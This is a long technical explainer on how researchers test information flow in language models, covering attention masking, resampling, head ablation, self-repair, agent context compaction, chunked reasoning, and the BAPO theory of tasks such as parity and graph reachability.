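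The divergence measures how much the predictions change, and a large change doesn't necessarily make them worse. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, used a similar measure on Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, at three stages of training. Statements about carrying a digit in addition strongly influenced later predictions at the second and third stages. But writing out the reasoning significantly improved accuracy only at the third stage, after the model had been through reinforcement learning.

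### How well resampling confirms the links

Because a masked model might behave strangely, Bogdan and colleagues checked the results with a method that needs no mask. They had the model write the rest of a solution 100 times with a given sentence in place, and 100 times from just before it, so that the model wrote something else there. The effect of sentence *i* on a later sentence *j* is

importance(i → j) = P(j appears | i kept) − P(j appears | i replaced)

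A later sentence "appears" if the new solution contains one with nearly the same meaning, according to a text-similarity model. Replacements that mean about the same as the original don't count. In a problem about page numbers, for example, the sentence "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" made the model 32 percentage points more likely to go back over its steps.

The two measures agreed only modestly. Their rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.20 and was positive in 19 of the 20 solutions. For sentences fewer than five apart, it averaged 0.34. One ranking therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other overall (0.20 squared) and about 12% at short distances.

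The two methods test different things, so they were unlikely to agree perfectly. Without the proposal to convert to decimal, the model might never write the conversion, so resampling shows that the proposal has a large effect on later steps. When the researchers mask the proposal, the conversion is already in the text and the model can continue from it. Resampling is also noisy. With 100 solutions on each side, the difference between two probabilities near 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points, and discarding similar replacements increases that error.

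The correlations show that suppression captures something real about how solutions develop, but they are too weak to confirm any particular link, such as the one from sentence 12 to sentence 66. Part of the agreement may also come from distance, if nearby sentences tend to affect each other more on both measures.

A separate test makes that explanation more plausible. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) labelled which steps in a solution build on which others, mostly using a language model. They then tried to predict these links from suppression scores for the reasoning model QwQ-32B on competition mathematics. The scores did better than chance, but not significantly better than always choosing the nearest steps. Errors in the automatic labels make any method look worse, but the nearest-step rule was scored against the same labels.

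### Planning sentences and receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues call sentences with an outsized influence on the rest of a solution "thought anchors". They found that these sentences typically make a plan or express doubt, including those where the model backtracks. The evidence comes mainly from resampling and attention patterns, not from suppressing attention.

The resampling test compared the final answers the model reached with and without each sentence. Sentences that expressed plans or doubt changed the answers more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. In the base-16 problem, the proposal to convert to decimal had the largest effect of any sentence. The paper lists five alternatives the model wrote in its place, and the two that led to the right answer also set out to convert the whole number.

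The ranking depends on the test, though. When the researchers interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately, calculations changed the answer most. Both results can be true because a plan determines which calculations the model writes, and those calculations supply the numbers it needs. Testing immediate answers doesn't show the value of sentence 13 because the only answer in the text at that point is 20.

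The attention evidence comes from receiver heads, the researchers' term for attention heads that focus on a few earlier sentences. For each head, they averaged the attention each sentence gets from sentences at least four places later. They calculated the kurtosis of these averages, which is high when a few values are far above the rest. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis tended to focus on the same sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks.

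A sentence's position also affects this score. Later sentences compete with more earlier ones for attention, but the sentences that follow them are closer on average. The researchers made only a small correction for this, though they didn't find that it invalidated their results.

To test whether receiver heads matter, they disabled different numbers of heads and had the model attempt 32 MATH problems 16 times each. For comparison, they disabled the same number of other heads in each layer, chosen at random where possible.

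| Heads disabled (of 1,920) | Receiver heads | Other heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Disabling 128 receiver heads or 128 other heads made no significant difference. The model lost 36 points with 512 receiver heads disabled and 27 points with 512 other heads disabled. This gap is statistically significant, so receiver heads seem to matter more. But 512 heads is over a quarter of the model's total, and disabling that many would have caused about three-quarters of the loss anyway.

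### Masks around filler tokens

A mask can also rule out an explanation by having almost no effect. Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that replacing a chain of thought with dots didn't help a model, but some newer models do benefit from meaningless filler. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) had models multiply four-digit numbers without writing any working. Placing the numbers 1 to 100 between the question and the answer raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 71.8% to 81.8%. A natural explanation is that the model works on the problem while it processes the filler, and that this work isn't visible in the text.

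The researchers tested this on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, by stopping the filler tokens from attending to anything before them, including the question. The answer could still attend to the question directly. With no worked examples in the prompt, the model scored 57.3% without filler, 60.9% with normal filler and 60.7% with filler whose attention was blocked. The filler kept nearly all its benefit even though it had no information about which numbers to multiply. The researchers suggest that filler may help by changing how attention is distributed or by shifting the positions of other tokens.

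They summarise the effect of their main masks as at most 1 to 2 points. The results for prompts with ten worked examples are less informative, because the two kinds of filler they masked hadn't raised accuracy with those prompts, so the masks had no gain to remove.

In further runs without examples, accuracy fell most, from 50.8% to 48.1%, when the filler tokens could not attend to one another. But accuracy in unmasked runs of the same test ranged from 47.2% to 50.8%, so a drop of that size may be noise. The researchers masked attention only in Qwen3-235B, so the cause of Claude's larger gain remains unknown.

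### Disabling the heads that retrieve information

In another experiment, disabling a small set of attention heads reduced a long-context score to zero. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) introduced LOCOS, a method for finding heads that retrieve information from a long text. They used NoLiMa, a test in which the question and the relevant sentence share few or no words. For example, a text of several thousand tokens might mention that Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower, and the question might ask who lives in France.

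Earlier methods looked for heads that attend to a word and copy it. A head that answers the question about France may instead attend to "Eiffel Tower" and make "Yuki" more likely. LOCOS therefore scores what a head contributes to the answer as well as where it attends. The contribution from the token at position *j* is

φ_j = α_j (u · W v_j)

Here α_j is the attention weight, v_j is the token's value, W is the matrix that turns the value into the head's output, and u is the direction that raises the answer's logit. In the paper's illustration, a head that gives "Eiffel Tower" 30% of its attention contributes almost nothing to "Yuki", while one that gives it 8% contributes 1.3. LOCOS adds up the contributions from the relevant sentence and subtracts the average contribution from an equally long stretch of other text.

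Disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B, about 4% of the total, lowered its NoLiMa score from 0.401 to 0.000. The score measures overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1. The model could still do simple sums and recall facts such as which country Paris is in. Disabling random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402, and disabling the 50 heads chosen by the best earlier method left it at 0.292.

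The result could be circular, because LOCOS selects heads that push towards the right answer, and removing them should make that answer less likely. To check this, Gema and colleagues disabled heads that also push towards the right answer but draw mostly on other parts of the text. The score stayed close to normal, so the effect depends on the information coming from the relevant sentence.

The sums and factual questions serve as negative controls. They show that the model still works, but questions as simple as "What is 47 + 23?" don't test whether it can still carry out a long calculation. The same 50 heads mattered a great deal on two other tests that need distant information. Accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, where the model combines facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, where it tracks objects through a story.

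The pattern was less consistent in other models. Across six models and these two tests, disabling the LOCOS heads caused the largest drop in only six of the 12 combinations. On MuSiQue, disabling the heads chosen by the older copying method caused a larger drop in three of the models.

Disabling 50 heads was enough here, but disabling 128 made no significant difference on MATH. The two experiments used different methods for choosing heads, and their tasks also differ. A NoLiMa answer is only a few tokens long, while a MATH solution can run to thousands. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that long solutions give a model many chances to correct errors and make up for missing heads.

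### Putting a model in an unfamiliar state

During training, a model can normally attend to every earlier sentence in its context window. Masking a sentence can put the model in an unfamiliar situation, where the text refers back to a sentence the model can't access. This alone may change its predictions, even if the model didn't need the sentence's content. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of suppression. The collapse that follows masking a text's first few tokens is an extreme case.

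One safeguard is to make the intervention gentler. Gema and colleagues replaced each chosen head's query with its average query over 50 sample texts, rather than setting the head's output to zero. The head then spread its attention roughly evenly instead of focusing on particular tokens. It still passed on information, which kept the activations reaching later layers closer to normal.

Another check is to apply an equally large intervention somewhere that shouldn't matter, as both head experiments did. If masking random sentences does as much damage as masking the chosen one, the damage isn't evidence that the chosen sentence mattered more than the others. The comparison works best when the random sentences normally get a similar amount of attention, since masking a sentence that gets little attention disturbs the model less.

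A third option is to train the model with the mask in place. *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026) describes a model that writes an attempt at each step, followed by the outcome. During fine-tuning, a mask hides the attempt from all later text once the outcome is complete, so the model can learn to put what it will need into the outcome. This training gets the model used to the mask, but it also changes the model, so the result may not apply to the original one. The attempt is also not completely isolated, because information from it can leak through the numbers computed for the outcome while the attempt is still visible, as happened with DeLise and Cromelin's secret codes.

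The filler-token result is less exposed to this objection. An unfamiliar state would normally lower accuracy, and the masks barely changed it.

### Other routes and compensation

Conversely, a cut can have little effect because the same information reaches the answer another way. In the base-16 solution, the model reaches 419,430 in sentence 32 and repeats it in sentence 33. Masking sentence 32 leaves the copy visible, so the measured effect may understate how much the model depends on the number.

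Dalton's addition experiment shows how this can mislead. In 273 + 454, the tens digits add up to 12, so the model writes 2 and carries 1, then adds 2 + 4 + 1 in the next step to get 7 hundreds. Dalton masked the step that uses the carry and kept the mask in place while the model wrote the rest of its solution. The relevant digit of the answer changed only slightly more often than when Dalton masked a random step. That result alone would suggest that the written carry is unimportant.

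But the step before it often states the carry too. When Dalton masked both steps, the fully trained model got the digit wrong significantly more often than with random pairs masked. The increase was similar in an earlier version of the model, but within the margin of error. Masking both steps also changed other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so the lost carry may not account for the whole effect.

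Models can also compensate internally, without a second copy of the information in the text. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a 7-billion-parameter model factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output from a different prompt. Later layers partly made up for the loss: some attention layers contributed more to the answer, and some of the small networks between them, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, lowered it less. In the middle of the model, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a layer that normally adds one point to the answer's logit would lower it by only about 0.3.

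Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect when they disabled single heads in several families of models. They define it as

self-repair = Δlogit − Δdirect

where Δlogit is the actual change in the correct token's logit and Δdirect is the change expected from losing the head's own contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and disabling it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount varied widely from one token to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

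Some self-repair comes from rescaling rather than from one part of the model taking over from another. Before a model computes its logits, it rescales its activations to a standard size. Removing a head that agrees with the others makes the total smaller, so the rescaling magnifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may account for about 30% of self-repair.

A small effect from one cut is therefore weak evidence that a step or a head is unimportant. Cutting several at once, as Dalton did, is a better test, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A 144-sentence solution has 10,296 pairs of sentences, so researchers need some idea of where the second copy might be.

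## Long tasks completed with short contexts

Blocking attention one sentence at a time is practical for a chain of a few thousand tokens. An AI agent, a model that works on a task by running commands and reading the results, can produce hundreds of thousands of tokens. The software that runs agents often shortens the agent's history as it grows, which researchers call context compaction. Usually the model writes a summary and the software removes the rest from the context. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that the full record may stay in storage, but the model no longer receives it.

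Compaction saves money because tokens cost more to generate when the context is long. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *You don't need long context* that serving three open-weight models costs 3.6 to 7 times as much per token with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token window. They also tested how much of its score an agent keeps when its context stays short.

### Three ways to handle an agent's history

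Belcak and colleagues gave each agent a task and let it run one command at a time. They compared three ways of handling the growing history:

- **Full history.** The software adds every command and result to a single conversation and removes nothing.
- **Compaction at a threshold.** The agent works normally until the conversation reaches a set length, such as 12,000 tokens. The software then tells the model to stop and write a recap of the facts it has established, the changes it has made, the approaches that failed and the remaining plan. A new conversation starts with the original task and the recap, and the cycle repeats whenever the conversation reaches the threshold.
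- **Compaction after every action.** The model receives the task and a short description of the current state, runs one command, reads the result and updates the description. The software then discards everything else.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) expresses the threshold as a fraction α of the context limit L. Compaction starts when

length of history ≥ αL

In the tightest setting that Belcak and colleagues used on most tasks, L is 16,000 tokens and α is 0.75. The last 4,000 tokens leave room for writing the recap.

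Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol were tested on six benchmarks of long tasks, with three or four token limits for each. Compacting the history when it reached a threshold, rather than keeping all of it, changed accuracy by −3.7 to +5.6 points for Claude and by −3.3 to +4.4 points for GPT.

Some of these results involve hardly any cut in information flow. With a 48,000-token limit on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, most tasks ended before the first compaction. The 16,000-token limit is a better test because, on the four benchmarks below, at least half the tasks needed one or more compactions. SWE-bench Multilingual covers nine programming languages, Terminal-Bench contains command-line tasks, and FRAMES questions require facts from 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles.

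| Benchmark | Claude, full history | Claude, 16K limit | GPT, full history | GPT, 16K limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 70.0% | 68.8% | 84.4% | 84.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 66.3% | 64.3% | 79.3% | 77.7% |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.2% | 48.3% | 87.6% | 85.4% |
| FRAMES | 81.0% | 79.6% | 90.2% | 87.1% |

The average loss is 0.9 points for Claude and 1.7 for GPT. Guessing would score almost zero on these tasks, so retention is about 99% and 98%, respectively. The gains elsewhere are less reliable than the losses on FRAMES, where both models did worse at all four limits. Claude's largest gain, 5.6 points, amounts to five of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks.

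Compacting after every action lowered scores only slightly, if at all. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude scored 70.2%, compared to 70.0% with full history, and GPT scored 82.4%, compared to 84.4%. On Terminal-Bench, Claude's score rose from 47.2% to 51.8% and GPT's fell from 87.6% to 84.3%. The median peak context was only 7,000 to 9,000 tokens, including the task, the latest result and the description of the state.

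Smaller open-weight models did less well. With the 16,000-token limit, all five that the researchers tested lost accuracy on SWE-bench Verified. Four lost between 3.6 and 13.4 points, and Qwen 3 Coder Next fell from 53.0% to 3.6%. Belcak and colleagues attribute Qwen's drop mainly to its wordiness, which left too little room for progress between compactions. Because the other four kept most of their scores, the drop is stronger evidence about this model than about how much information the tasks require.

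### Long documents kept in files

For questions about long documents, Belcak and colleagues put the text in files instead of the prompt. The agent could search for words and read passages of up to 8,000 characters. One question was which industries had the most consumer-related infringements over three decades, excluding broadcasting. The four documents contained about 404,000 characters. The agent searched for terms such as "infringement notices" and then read a 28-line passage with the industries, counts and dates.

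The baseline model received the text directly. The scores for files below come from runs with a 16,000-token limit:

| Benchmark | Claude, text in prompt | Claude, files | GPT, text in prompt | GPT, files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | 68.0% | 67.6% | 70.8% | 72.6% |
| AA-LCR | 65.0% | 84.0% | 82.0% | 83.0% |
| LOONG | 70.1% | 79.3% | 79.3% | 82.7% |
| RULER | 62.5% | 95.7% | 65.5% | 96.4% |
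| BABILong | 67.1% | 92.0% | 70.7% | 94.0% |

The largest gains probably exaggerate the advantage of short contexts. BABILong has 550 questions at five text lengths, the longest about a million tokens. If the questions are spread evenly, the longest texts alone would total about 110 million tokens. Across all 550 questions, the Claude baseline took in only 72 million tokens and the GPT baseline 69 million, so neither can have received every text in full.

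The agents also wrote much more before answering. On LOONG, which asks about sets of financial reports, legal cases or academic papers, Claude produced 0.3 million tokens as the baseline and 6.7 million as an agent. On LongBench v2, where it wrote about the same amount in both setups, its accuracy hardly changed. These results are better evidence that a short context is enough for these questions than that it is an advantage.

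The agents seldom needed compaction on these tasks. On LongBench v2 and LOONG, the total length of Claude's conversations stayed roughly constant as the documents grew. Answering a typical question required only short passages from these long documents.

### Narrowed and severed channels

The agents could use information from outside their short contexts, so their success doesn't show that they rely on local heuristics. The agent with the infringement question found the evidence the question was meant to require, and its search tool could bring in information from anywhere in the documents. In the software tasks, the recap and the edited files carried earlier work forward. A language model trained with a four-token window has no such way to recover text outside that window.

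Compaction therefore reduces the information that passes between distant parts of a task but doesn't eliminate it. If a model's score holds up under compaction, this shows that the model needs to carry only a little information from one stretch of work to the next. That information may still come from hundreds of thousands of tokens back, and the answer may depend on it completely.

Belcak and colleagues give a counterexample in which a narrow channel must eventually fail. An agent has a tool that tosses a coin and reports the result. After many tosses, someone asks for the outcome of a particular one. A recap with a fixed maximum length can't record an ever-growing list of random outcomes.

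A recap of 1,000 tokens, each chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000, can take 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ forms, or about 2¹⁶⁶¹⁰. There are 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of 20,000 coin tosses, so many different sequences must share the same recap. *KVMem* (2026) argues more generally that if two histories have the same summary, a model can't reliably answer a later question about something that differs between them from the summary alone.

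As a remedy, Belcak and colleagues suggest saving every message in a file that the agent can search. The agent can then look up any toss while keeping its context short, but the file adds another channel for distant information. They also compare their results with Alan Turing's account of computation, in which a machine needs to take in only a bounded amount at a time. Turing's machine also has an unlimited tape to write on and read back, much like the agent's files.

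Researchers have to remove each channel separately to find out how much it contributes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for software tasks in *CompAct-Bench*. They chose tasks that an agent had solved in all three trial runs, stopped one successful run partway through, and had an agent continue without the run's history. The agent received either a summary and the edited files, only the edited files, or neither, in which case it started from the original files.

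| Point at which the history was removed | Neither | Edited files only | Edited files and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the way through | 48.5% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| 50% | 35.5% | 58.1% | 72.7% |
| 75% | 15.6% | 71.9% | 86.1% |

At the 75% point, the edited files raised accuracy by 56.3 points and the summary added another 14.2. An experiment that removed only the conversation would have left the larger information channel, the files, in place. Agents with neither the files nor the summary could still read the task and start again, which probably explains why they did better when the cut came early, with more of the work still ahead.

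Agents doing web research leave less in files, because most of the evidence they find is in the conversation. Accuracy on research tasks was 52.9% when compaction came a quarter of the way through and 34.6% when it came three-quarters of the way through. The reliance on evidence in the conversation may also explain why losses were most consistent on FRAMES, the Wikipedia benchmark, in the experiments by Belcak and colleagues.

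Across all 200 of its tasks, *CompAct-Bench* reports much less favourable results for compaction. Twelve models wrote the summaries, and the agents that continued from them solved 56.7% of the tasks on average, or 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve. The conditions were harsher. Each summary had to be about a tenth as long as the history, and the agent had only as many actions left as the original successful run had used from that point, so it had little chance to find a lost fact again. Compaction may not account for the entire drop from 100%, because a task solved three times in a row will sometimes fail on a fourth attempt, even with its full history.

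Chen and colleagues found two common ways that summaries caused failure. When a summary left out information, the agent often repeated earlier work until it ran out of actions. When a summary presented a tentative finding as settled, the agent tended to stop too early. Other losses may not affect the final score, so *Lost in Context Compaction* separately tests whether agents still follow side constraints after compaction. For example, an agent might fix a program correctly but forget that the user told it not to change a certain file.

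### Reasoning in chunks

A long chain of thought can also pass through a narrow channel. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, interrupted models at regular intervals and deleted most of their reasoning. In the main experiment, the model writes up to 8,000 tokens. The software then clears the context and restarts the model with the question, the first 100 tokens of its reasoning and the last 4,000. The model adds another 4,000 tokens before the next reset. With chunks of C tokens, a carry-over of *m* tokens and at most I chunks, the model can write

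C + (I − 1)(C − m)

tokens in total. Five chunks give 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000.

Resetting the context cuts off information flow more completely than a sliding window, which can leak information, as it did with DeLise and Cromelin's secret codes. At each reset, the software discards the numbers computed for earlier tokens and processes the carried-over text afresh, so only information in that text can reach the next context.

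Models could reason this way without being trained to. For three models trained on the output of DeepSeek R1, the table compares chunked reasoning with normal reasoning limited to 32,000 tokens. GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Model size | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 29.3% → 37.2% | 23.6% → 29.5% | 33.9% → 34.6% | 19.2% → 19.9% |
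| 7B | 54.4% → 64.1% | 40.5% → 47.1% | 50.7% → 50.2% | 37.9% → 39.7% |
| 14B | 68.9% → 71.8% | 52.8% → 52.5% | 55.6% → 57.5% | 51.5% → 52.2% |

Part of the gain may come from thinking longer. In tests of the smallest model, normal reasoning stopped improving at about 32,000 tokens, while chunked reasoning kept improving well beyond that.

The researchers then trained the smallest model with reinforcement learning. With 24,000 tokens of thinking in 8,000-token chunks, it matched or beat a model trained to write 24,000 tokens with all its earlier tokens visible. A model trained to finish within 8,000 tokens did 5.5% worse than the chunked one. The later chunks therefore helped, either by building on earlier results or by giving the model another try at the problem.

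The carry-over could be small. With 8,000-token chunks, the three models in the table did about as well when the software passed on 1,000 tokens as when it passed on 7,000. Qwen3 30B, which tends to write longer solutions, did better on mathematics and code with a larger carry-over. Shortening the chunks to 2,000 tokens usually lowered scores a lot, and the models often failed to finish.

Aghajohari and colleagues used crosswords to find a task that would break the method, because a solver needs to remember the words already in the grid. On 7-by-7 puzzles, two larger models did about as well reasoning in chunks as they did with all their reasoning in context. They did worse on 14-by-14 puzzles, as expected if the filled grid no longer fits in the text carried over between chunks. The researchers also say the method could never work for retrieving facts from a long text, because that requires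 information from the whole context.

The question stays visible in all of these tests, which matters a great deal. In *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling*, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on AIME 2025 soon stopped improving once the problem had dropped out of a plain sliding window. With the prompt kept visible, the model scored 33.9% with a 4,096-token window and 35.8% with an 8,192-token window, compared with 34.2% with full attention.

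A prompt of perhaps 100 tokens can therefore determine whether a solution of 20,000 or more tokens succeeds. Losing the attention sinks is probably not the main cause of failure, since accuracy on GSM8K collapsed under a 64-token window even with the sinks visible.

A narrow window can also make a model write more. With a window of 2,048 tokens plus the prompt, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell to 27.7%, and the average solution grew from about 19,000 tokens to 48,000. On LiveCodeBench, the model needed a window of at least 16,384 tokens to match full attention. It would start writing a function, then reason in comments for thousands of tokens, and by the time it returned to the code, the beginning could be outside the window.

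### What "long-context" benchmarks measure

Before these experiments, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2024) had argued in *Are Long-LLMs A Necessity For Long-Context Tasks?* that most long-context tasks are "short-context solvable", meaning that they need only short contexts. They had GPT-4 work through long texts in pieces, with no more than 4,000 tokens visible at once. It did at least as well this way as when it received each text whole.

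Their theoretical argument defines the minimal necessary context as the smallest part X̃ of the input X that has as much information about the answer Y as the whole input:

I(X̃; Y) = I(X; Y)

Such a part always exists, but it isn't always short. X̃ might be one sentence if the task is to find a character's name in a novel, but it includes every mention of rain if the task is to count them. The theory alone can't show that most tasks need little context, so that claim depends on experiments.

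A benchmark's input length is a poor guide to the size of X̃. *100-LongBench* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) builds long inputs by surrounding an article needed for the task with other articles until the text reaches a chosen length, such as 128,000 tokens. The needed article stays the same size however much padding is added. This is a useful test of whether a model can find and use the right passage among many others, but an agent with a search tool could often turn the task back into a short one.

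The benchmark also removes questions that a model can answer with no text at all, and it tries to separate skill with long inputs from general ability. Yang and colleagues take a model's average score at 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens as its base ability, B. At a longer length *l*, where the model scores S, they define

LongScore = (S − B) / B

A LongScore of −20% means that the model lost a fifth of its short-text score.

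| Model | Base ability | Average at 8K to 128K tokens | Average LongScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.1 | 40.7 | −31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4 | 39.8 | −30.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.0 | 36.3 | −17.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.7 | 20.4 | −28.8% |

The four models rank in the same order by average long-context score as by their scores on short texts. Qwen2.5-14B comes first on both, but it loses the largest share of its score as the text grows, while Llama 3.1 8B loses the smallest. For the test, the researchers extended the Qwen models' context limit beyond the original 32,000 tokens.

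Like the mirage score, LongScore does not correct for guessing. If guessing yields 25%, a model whose score falls from 45% on short texts to 35% on long ones has a LongScore of −22%, but it has lost half its advantage over guessing. The researchers also warn that the measure becomes unstable when a model's base ability is low.

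## Tasks that cannot be solved from local information

If a model's score doesn't drop when long-range information flow is cut, either the task didn't need distant information or the cut failed to block it. Positive controls, which are tasks known for certain to need distant information, can rule out the second possibility. The best ones are simple enough to prove mathematically that they can't be solved from local information.

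### Parity

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string has an odd number of ones and 0 if it has an even number. The string 1 0 1 1 0 has three ones, so its parity is 1. Suppose someone chooses every bit by tossing a fair coin, then hides one of them. A hidden 1 reverses the parity of the visible bits and a hidden 0 leaves it unchanged. The two are equally likely, so

P(parity = 1 | all bits but one) = 1/2

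This holds whichever bit is hidden and whatever the others are. No method can beat 50%, however much computing power it uses.

Other tasks that seem to depend on the whole input are much less sensitive to a single hidden bit. One example is deciding whether a string of 101 random bits has more ones than zeros. A hidden bit matters only if exactly 50 of the other 100 bits are ones, which happens about 8% of the time, so the best guess is still right 96% of the time. Even if a test designer uses strings of 201 bits in which the majority is always a single bit, hiding a random bit lowers the best possible accuracy only to about 75%, still well above chance.

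Researchers can calculate exactly what a model should score on parity, on average, if the cut works. In the 28-layer model with a four-token window, only the last 85 tokens can affect the answer. If the model has to give the parity of 100 bits straight away, with one token per bit, at least 15 bits can't affect its answer, and its expected accuracy is 50%. Guessing on 1,000 such strings would score between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time. A score of 60% would therefore show that information was getting past the cut.

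The control works only if the model can compute parity without the cut, since a score already at chance (50%) can't fall. *Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research showing that transformers can represent parity but have trouble learning a method that works for strings of any length.

### Distance and bandwidth

Parity depends on every bit, but very little information has to pass from one part of the string to another. A reader can keep a single running bit and flip it at every 1, so that bit is all they need to remember from the first half, however long it is. An agent could find the parity of a million bits with a one-bit recap. Parity can therefore reveal whether a cut blocks all information from part of the string, but it is a poor test of a cut that only limits how much information gets through.

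Graph reachability can require much more. The input is a list of one-way links between nodes, and the question is whether a route leads from one named node to another. Suppose the list links each of 100 starting nodes to a different one of 100 end nodes, and the question comes afterwards. There are 100! possible pairings, and any two of them give different answers to at least one question. A summary written before the question arrives has to distinguish all of them, which takes

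log₂(100!) ≈ 525 bits

A model that can look back at the list doesn't need this summary, because it can find the one link that leaves the named starting node. But looking back is less useful if each route has three links, such as A → B → C → D. The question names A and D, so the model can find the first and last links. The middle link, B → C, contains neither name, so the model can't recognise it until it has read the first or last link.

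### The bounded attention prefix oracle

Schnabel and colleagues built a mathematical model of these two channels, the summary and the look-up, which they call the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO). It splits an input of *n* tokens after some position *k* into a prefix and a suffix, and has three parts:

- A function *f* reads the prefix and produces a summary of *a* bits, without access to the suffix.
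- A function *g* reads the suffix and decides, for each prefix token separately, whether to look that token up. At most *b* tokens get through.
- A function *h* computes the answer from the summary, the tokens that got through and the suffix.

A BAPO solves a problem *p* if

h(f(x₁…x_k), G, x_{k+1}…x_n, k) = p(x₁…x_n)

for every input and every split, where G is the set of tokens that got through. If *g* selects more than *b* tokens, the answer must be correct whichever *b* of them are in G. The summary has to come first because of the causal mask in language models.

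A problem is BAPO-easy if some fixed *a* and *b* are enough for inputs of any length, and BAPO-hard if the values it needs grow with input length.

| Problem | Summary bits (*a*) | Tokens looked up (*b*) | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the item at a given position | 0 | 1 | easy |
| Decide whether two bit strings are identical | 1 | 1 | easy |
| Find the parity of a bit string | 1 | 0 | easy |
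| Decide whether any number in a list cancels the last one | 0 | 1 | easy |
| Decide whether any two numbers in a list cancel the last one | grows with the list | few | hard |
| Decide whether ones outnumber zeros | log₂ n | 0 | hard |
| Decide whether a route connects two nodes | grows with the number of links | few | hard |

To prove that a problem is hard, Schnabel and colleagues construct more than 2^a prefixes that all contain the tokens *g* would look up. There are only 2^a possible summaries, so two of these prefixes must share one. They then find a suffix for which the two prefixes have different correct answers. Because *h* receives identical information in both cases, it must get one of them wrong.

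The three functions can do unlimited computation, so a hardness proof applies to any method. A proof that a task is BAPO-easy guarantees much less, because a real transformer may be unable to compute the summary. Parity, for example, needs only a one-bit summary in the BAPO model. But in a different theoretical model that also limits what transformers can compute, they need a chain of thought that grows in proportion to the string.

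The labels also describe how a requirement grows with input size, so they can be misleading at practical sizes. Comparing the number of ones with the number of zeros is hard in theory, but a running count takes at most 8 bits for a list of 201 items and 20 bits for a million. Some problems in the easy class also need 8 bits.

### How real models do on easy and hard problems

Schnabel and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a smaller model from each family, and had the models answer without writing out any reasoning. They used inputs of about 6, 50, 100 and 200 items, with 100 examples at each length. In the reachability test, the links formed two separate chains, and the two named nodes were either on the same chain or on different ones.

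Most models did well on the easy problems at every length. On the three hard ones (reachability, comparing ones with zeros, and finding two numbers that cancel a third), accuracy fell as the input grew, and at length 200 no model beat random guessing, which on 100 yes-or-no questions means scoring within about 10 points of 50%.

The same pattern appeared in more realistic tasks. The models were much better at finding the one negative hotel review in a set than at deciding whether most reviews were positive. They also had trouble tracing which letter a variable held after a chain of assignments in Python, which is a reachability problem written as code.

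The researchers conclude that language models can pass only a small, fixed amount of information accurately from one part of a text to another. The results fit this explanation but don't rule out others. Comparing the number of ones and zeros in a string of length 200 requires passing on only 8 bits, about half the information in one token from a vocabulary of 100,000, so a model might fail because it can't count reliably, even if it has room to pass on the count. The models also did poorly on one easy problem, deciding whether two sets written as bit strings overlap, and the researchers attribute this to trouble with positions.

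### What chain of thought changes

Writing out the steps can turn a hard problem into a series of easy ones. In the route A → B → C → D, a model that has written "A leads to B" can use the name B to look up the next link. Schnabel and colleagues prove that a BAPO with a two-bit summary and three looked-up tokens can solve any problem a computer can solve if it can write enough intermediate tokens. It simulates a computer one step at a time.

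With no limit on their reasoning, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did very well on the hard problems, but they sometimes wrote more than 10,000 tokens. Ordinary models improved only modestly when they were allowed up to about 250 words of reasoning.

Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Reasoning about Reasoning* that some of this length is unavoidable. For a BAPO with fixed *a* and *b*, the reasoning on all three hard problems must grow at least in proportion to the input. Other hard problems need less reasoning. For example, if every node has exactly one outgoing link, following ten links takes about ten written steps, however long the full list of links is.

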